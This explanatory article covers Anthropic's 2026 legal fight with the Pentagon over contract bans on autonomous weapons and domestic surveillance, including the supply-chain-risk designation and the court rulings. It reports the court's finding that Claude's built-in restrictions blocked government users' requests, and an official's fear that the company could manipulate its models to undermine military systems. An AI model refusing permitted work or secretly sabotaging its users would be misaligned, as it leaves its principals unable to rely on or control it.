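Musk promised not to support the use of these weapons, yet his company, xAI, agreed to terms that could allow it. It is unclear whether Altman faces the same conflict, because his signature is unconfirmed. A signatory who wanted to be sure of keeping the promise would have asked for an exception, as Anthropic did, but accepting the terms does not prove that xAI has helped anyone build or use such a weapon.

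### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic did not object to military work. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude for military purposes since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax either restriction. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* summarised the company's position on weapons as a refusal to let Claude "kill without a human hand".

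The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because existing laws and military policies already dealt with these subjects. It said it did not intend to use Claude in either way. If so, accepting the restrictions would have made little difference to either side. The disagreement was over who could change the rules, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies but needs the company's consent to change a contract.

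Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. Canadian Lawyer called this almost unprecedented for an American company, because the government normally applies the label to suppliers linked to opponents such as China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Hegseth had concluded that Anthropic could not be trusted and might manipulate its models to undermine military use of classified systems.

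On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's contract did roughly what the 2018 pledge asks of its signatories, although neither the company nor Amodei is known to have made that promise. The signatories objected in principle to letting a machine decide to kill, whereas Amodei's objection would disappear if the technology became good enough. He wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve their reliability. The pledge would have ruled out that offer, because it bars signatories from taking part in development.

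### The court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on the use of AI. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026). The ruling left the other designation in place, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

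The Pentagon was already replacing Claude. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was also beginning to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

Two weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority gave three main reasons:

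- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from performing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
- The two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was already under way, so the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

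The last reason is the government's best argument, because an army has a legitimate interest in knowing before an operation whether its software will work. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, and the designation went further by also restricting contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. The law allows such a step only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

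The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. On 13 October, it asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

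As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the government.

The judges did not have to decide whether lethal autonomous weapons are acceptable. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy AI from companies that accept its terms. A company that refuses may lose the business without preventing the weapon. Even so, employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

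Tegmark concluded from the February dispute that people's safety and rights should not be left "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and he called on lawmakers to turn Anthropic's two restrictions into law. The 2018 signatories had also wanted laws, and made their promise because there were none. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a meeting in New York were still urging governments to begin negotiating a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute.
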